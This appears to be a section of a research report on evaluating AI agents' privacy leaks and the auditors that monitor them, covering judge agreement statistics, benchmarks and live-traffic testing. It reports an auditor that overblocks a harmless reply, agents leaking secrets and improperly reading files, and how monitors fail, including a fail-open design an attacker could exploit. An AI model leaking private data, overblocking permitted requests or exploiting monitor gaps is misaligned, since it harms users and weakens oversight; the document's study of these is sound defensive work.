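A leak rate depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In one part of *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, the same model ran the same 485 scenarios in eight software frameworks for connecting agents. Unauthorized disclosures appeared in 0.29% of the recorded events with Google's framework and 43.38% with AutoGen. The rate also depends on how strong the attacker is, as *MosaicLeaks* showed with its stronger observer. Researchers should therefore report the framework, the attacker and the judge with each result, and the attacker should be at least as capable as the recipients the builder is worried about.

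Most studies use a language model as the judge because people can't read thousands of records. To check the judge, researchers compare its verdicts with those of human reviewers, often with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

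Like the judge in *PrivacyBench*, judges in other tests do well when they only have to recognize a disclosed secret. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), the judge agreed with people on 95.5% of 157 protected details (kappa 0.89). Its developers attribute this agreement largely to clear written rules about what was private. *MuPPET* (2026) reports kappas between 0.87 and 0.92 on 103 samples. The judge in *CI-Work* (2026) matched the majority of three reviewers in 88% of cases but tended to miss subtle leaks, so its developers treat their leak rates as a lower bound.

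Judging whether a fact can be inferred is much harder. In *BodhiPromptShield*, Ma, Wu and Yan (2026) tested software that replaces sensitive details with placeholders before an agent sees them. They asked a language model to judge from the edited text whether a reader could still learn or confidently infer a given fact. The model answered yes for 81.4% of 102 examples and a person for 57.8%, and their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.09. A second person, working independently, had a kappa of 0.74 with the first. The best of three other judges, a model with 70 billion parameters, reached 0.49.

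According to the human reviewer, the editing methods reduced the share of facts that a reader could infer from 100% to between 24% and 53%. The judge's figures hardly differed between methods, so a study that relied on them would have concluded that effective software was almost useless. Today's strongest models might do better than these judges. But a cumulative auditor depends on the same kind of judgment, so its builder should have people check a sample before trusting the score.

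A judge that agrees with people on one set of examples may not do so on another. *PrivAct* (2026) uses a small judge from PrivacyLens, a set of invented privacy scenarios for agents, and cites an earlier check in which that judge's agreement with people was 0.82. When Ma and colleagues checked the same judge on their own material, agreement was about 0.51, while two human readers agreed with each other at 0.92. The judge's cutoff for flagging a leak may also need adjusting. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, the judge would have missed 6 of 32 leaks in the calibration sample with the cutoff from an earlier benchmark, and a new cutoff reduced this to 2.

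Human reviewers don't always agree with each other either. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 599 people on whether agents' messages leaked sensitive information. Pairs of reviewers agreed 78.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.56. They had to decide what was appropriate to share, which reasonable people disagree about. The reviewers in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* only had to decide whether a message disclosed one specified value, and they reached 0.85. A more precise policy therefore makes an auditor easier to test as well as to run.

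Agreement figures are misleading when leaks are rare. Suppose a reviewer and a judge each flag 10 of 1,000 releases but never the same one. They agree on 98% of the releases without agreeing on a single leak, and kappa is about −0.01. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports this pattern. One judge had a kappa of 0.85 for improper file reading but slightly below zero for two rarer kinds of violation. The builder should give reviewers a sample with many suspected leaks and report how many of them the reviewers and the judge both flagged.

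### Tests in working software

Many privacy tests give the agent a prepared set of records and ask only for its final message. In *AgentPrivArena*, Wang and Zhang (2026) had agents work in real email, chat, calendar, wiki and social media programs, run on a private network and filled with invented records. Wang and Zhang converted 389 of the 493 PrivacyLens scenarios into tasks. The agents had to find the records themselves, and they sometimes searched for the wrong words or tried to open an email that was no longer there.

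This gave them more material to combine. They read an average of 5.1 records per task, compared with 1.9 in the prepared versions. They read eight or more in 14.3% of runs, compared with 0.2% of the prepared ones.

Wang and Zhang also tested an auditor that follows the whole task. After the agent reads something, a language model lists the pieces of information in it, along with whom each is about and who is meant to receive it. Before the agent sends a message, the model checks it against this list and allows it, asks for a vaguer version or blocks it. The share of tasks with a leak, averaged over five agents, fell from 46.8% to 17.8%, compared with 43.0% for a privacy instruction alone. Average helpfulness, on a scale from 0 to 3, was almost unchanged at 2.59, down from 2.60, but the amount of text the models processed roughly doubled.

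Recording each stage made it possible to see where the auditor failed. Its list included only 70.5% of the protected items the agents had read, so the rest were missing when it checked the outgoing message. A better decision rule wouldn't help with those missing items.

Some bad failures also don't show up in the averages. In one task, a colleague asks in a public channel about a patient's appointment. The auditor rejects a draft that mentions ongoing care, then another that says only that the appointment is next Thursday. The agent finally replies that it can't share appointment details there. The judges found no leak but gave the reply zero for helpfulness. A test that reported only leaks would have counted this as a success. Such failures weren't more common overall with the auditor, since 11.1% of messages scored zero with it and 12.4% without it.

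The 17.8% is less certain than the 46.8% because the three language models that voted on each message agreed least when the auditor was on, with kappas between 0.61 and 0.71. Wang and Zhang had not yet compared the votes with human judgments.

Their software also clears the records after each task, so it can't be used to test whether a ledger helps over several weeks. A builder could adapt the software by keeping the ledger between tasks and giving the same recipients a series of tasks that each contain part of a secret. The builder should also switch off the auditor mid-task to see what happens. Wang and Zhang designed their auditor to let messages through if it fails, which keeps the agent working but gives an attacker a reason to make it fail.

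### Leak rates in real use

As with TOP-Bench, the leak rates from these tests don't predict how often agents leak in practice, because researchers choose cases where a leak is likely. Tamber and colleagues, for example, kept only scenarios where a test agent had leaked something. A human audit like the one in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025), the paper that introduced TOP-Bench, can confirm a judge's labels but can't show how common such cases are. Synthetic tests are still useful for comparing auditors if they are all tested on the same cases.

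Companies have published very little about how cumulative auditors for AI agents perform in daily use. The leak rates in this section all come from benchmarks, not deployed agents. Nobody outside these companies can say how often real releases complete a protected inference, so the rate of 100 in a million used above is only an illustration.

A company can collect some of this evidence itself by running the auditor on live traffic without letting it block anything. Reviewers can read a sample of the alarms to estimate how many are false. Missed leaks are harder to find. In the example, the monitor lets through 979,912 releases, of which 10 are leaks, so a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of including at least one. The company would have to plant invented secrets in its systems, each split across several files and sessions, and count how many the auditor catches. That count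 would cover only the kinds of inference that the testers had thought of.
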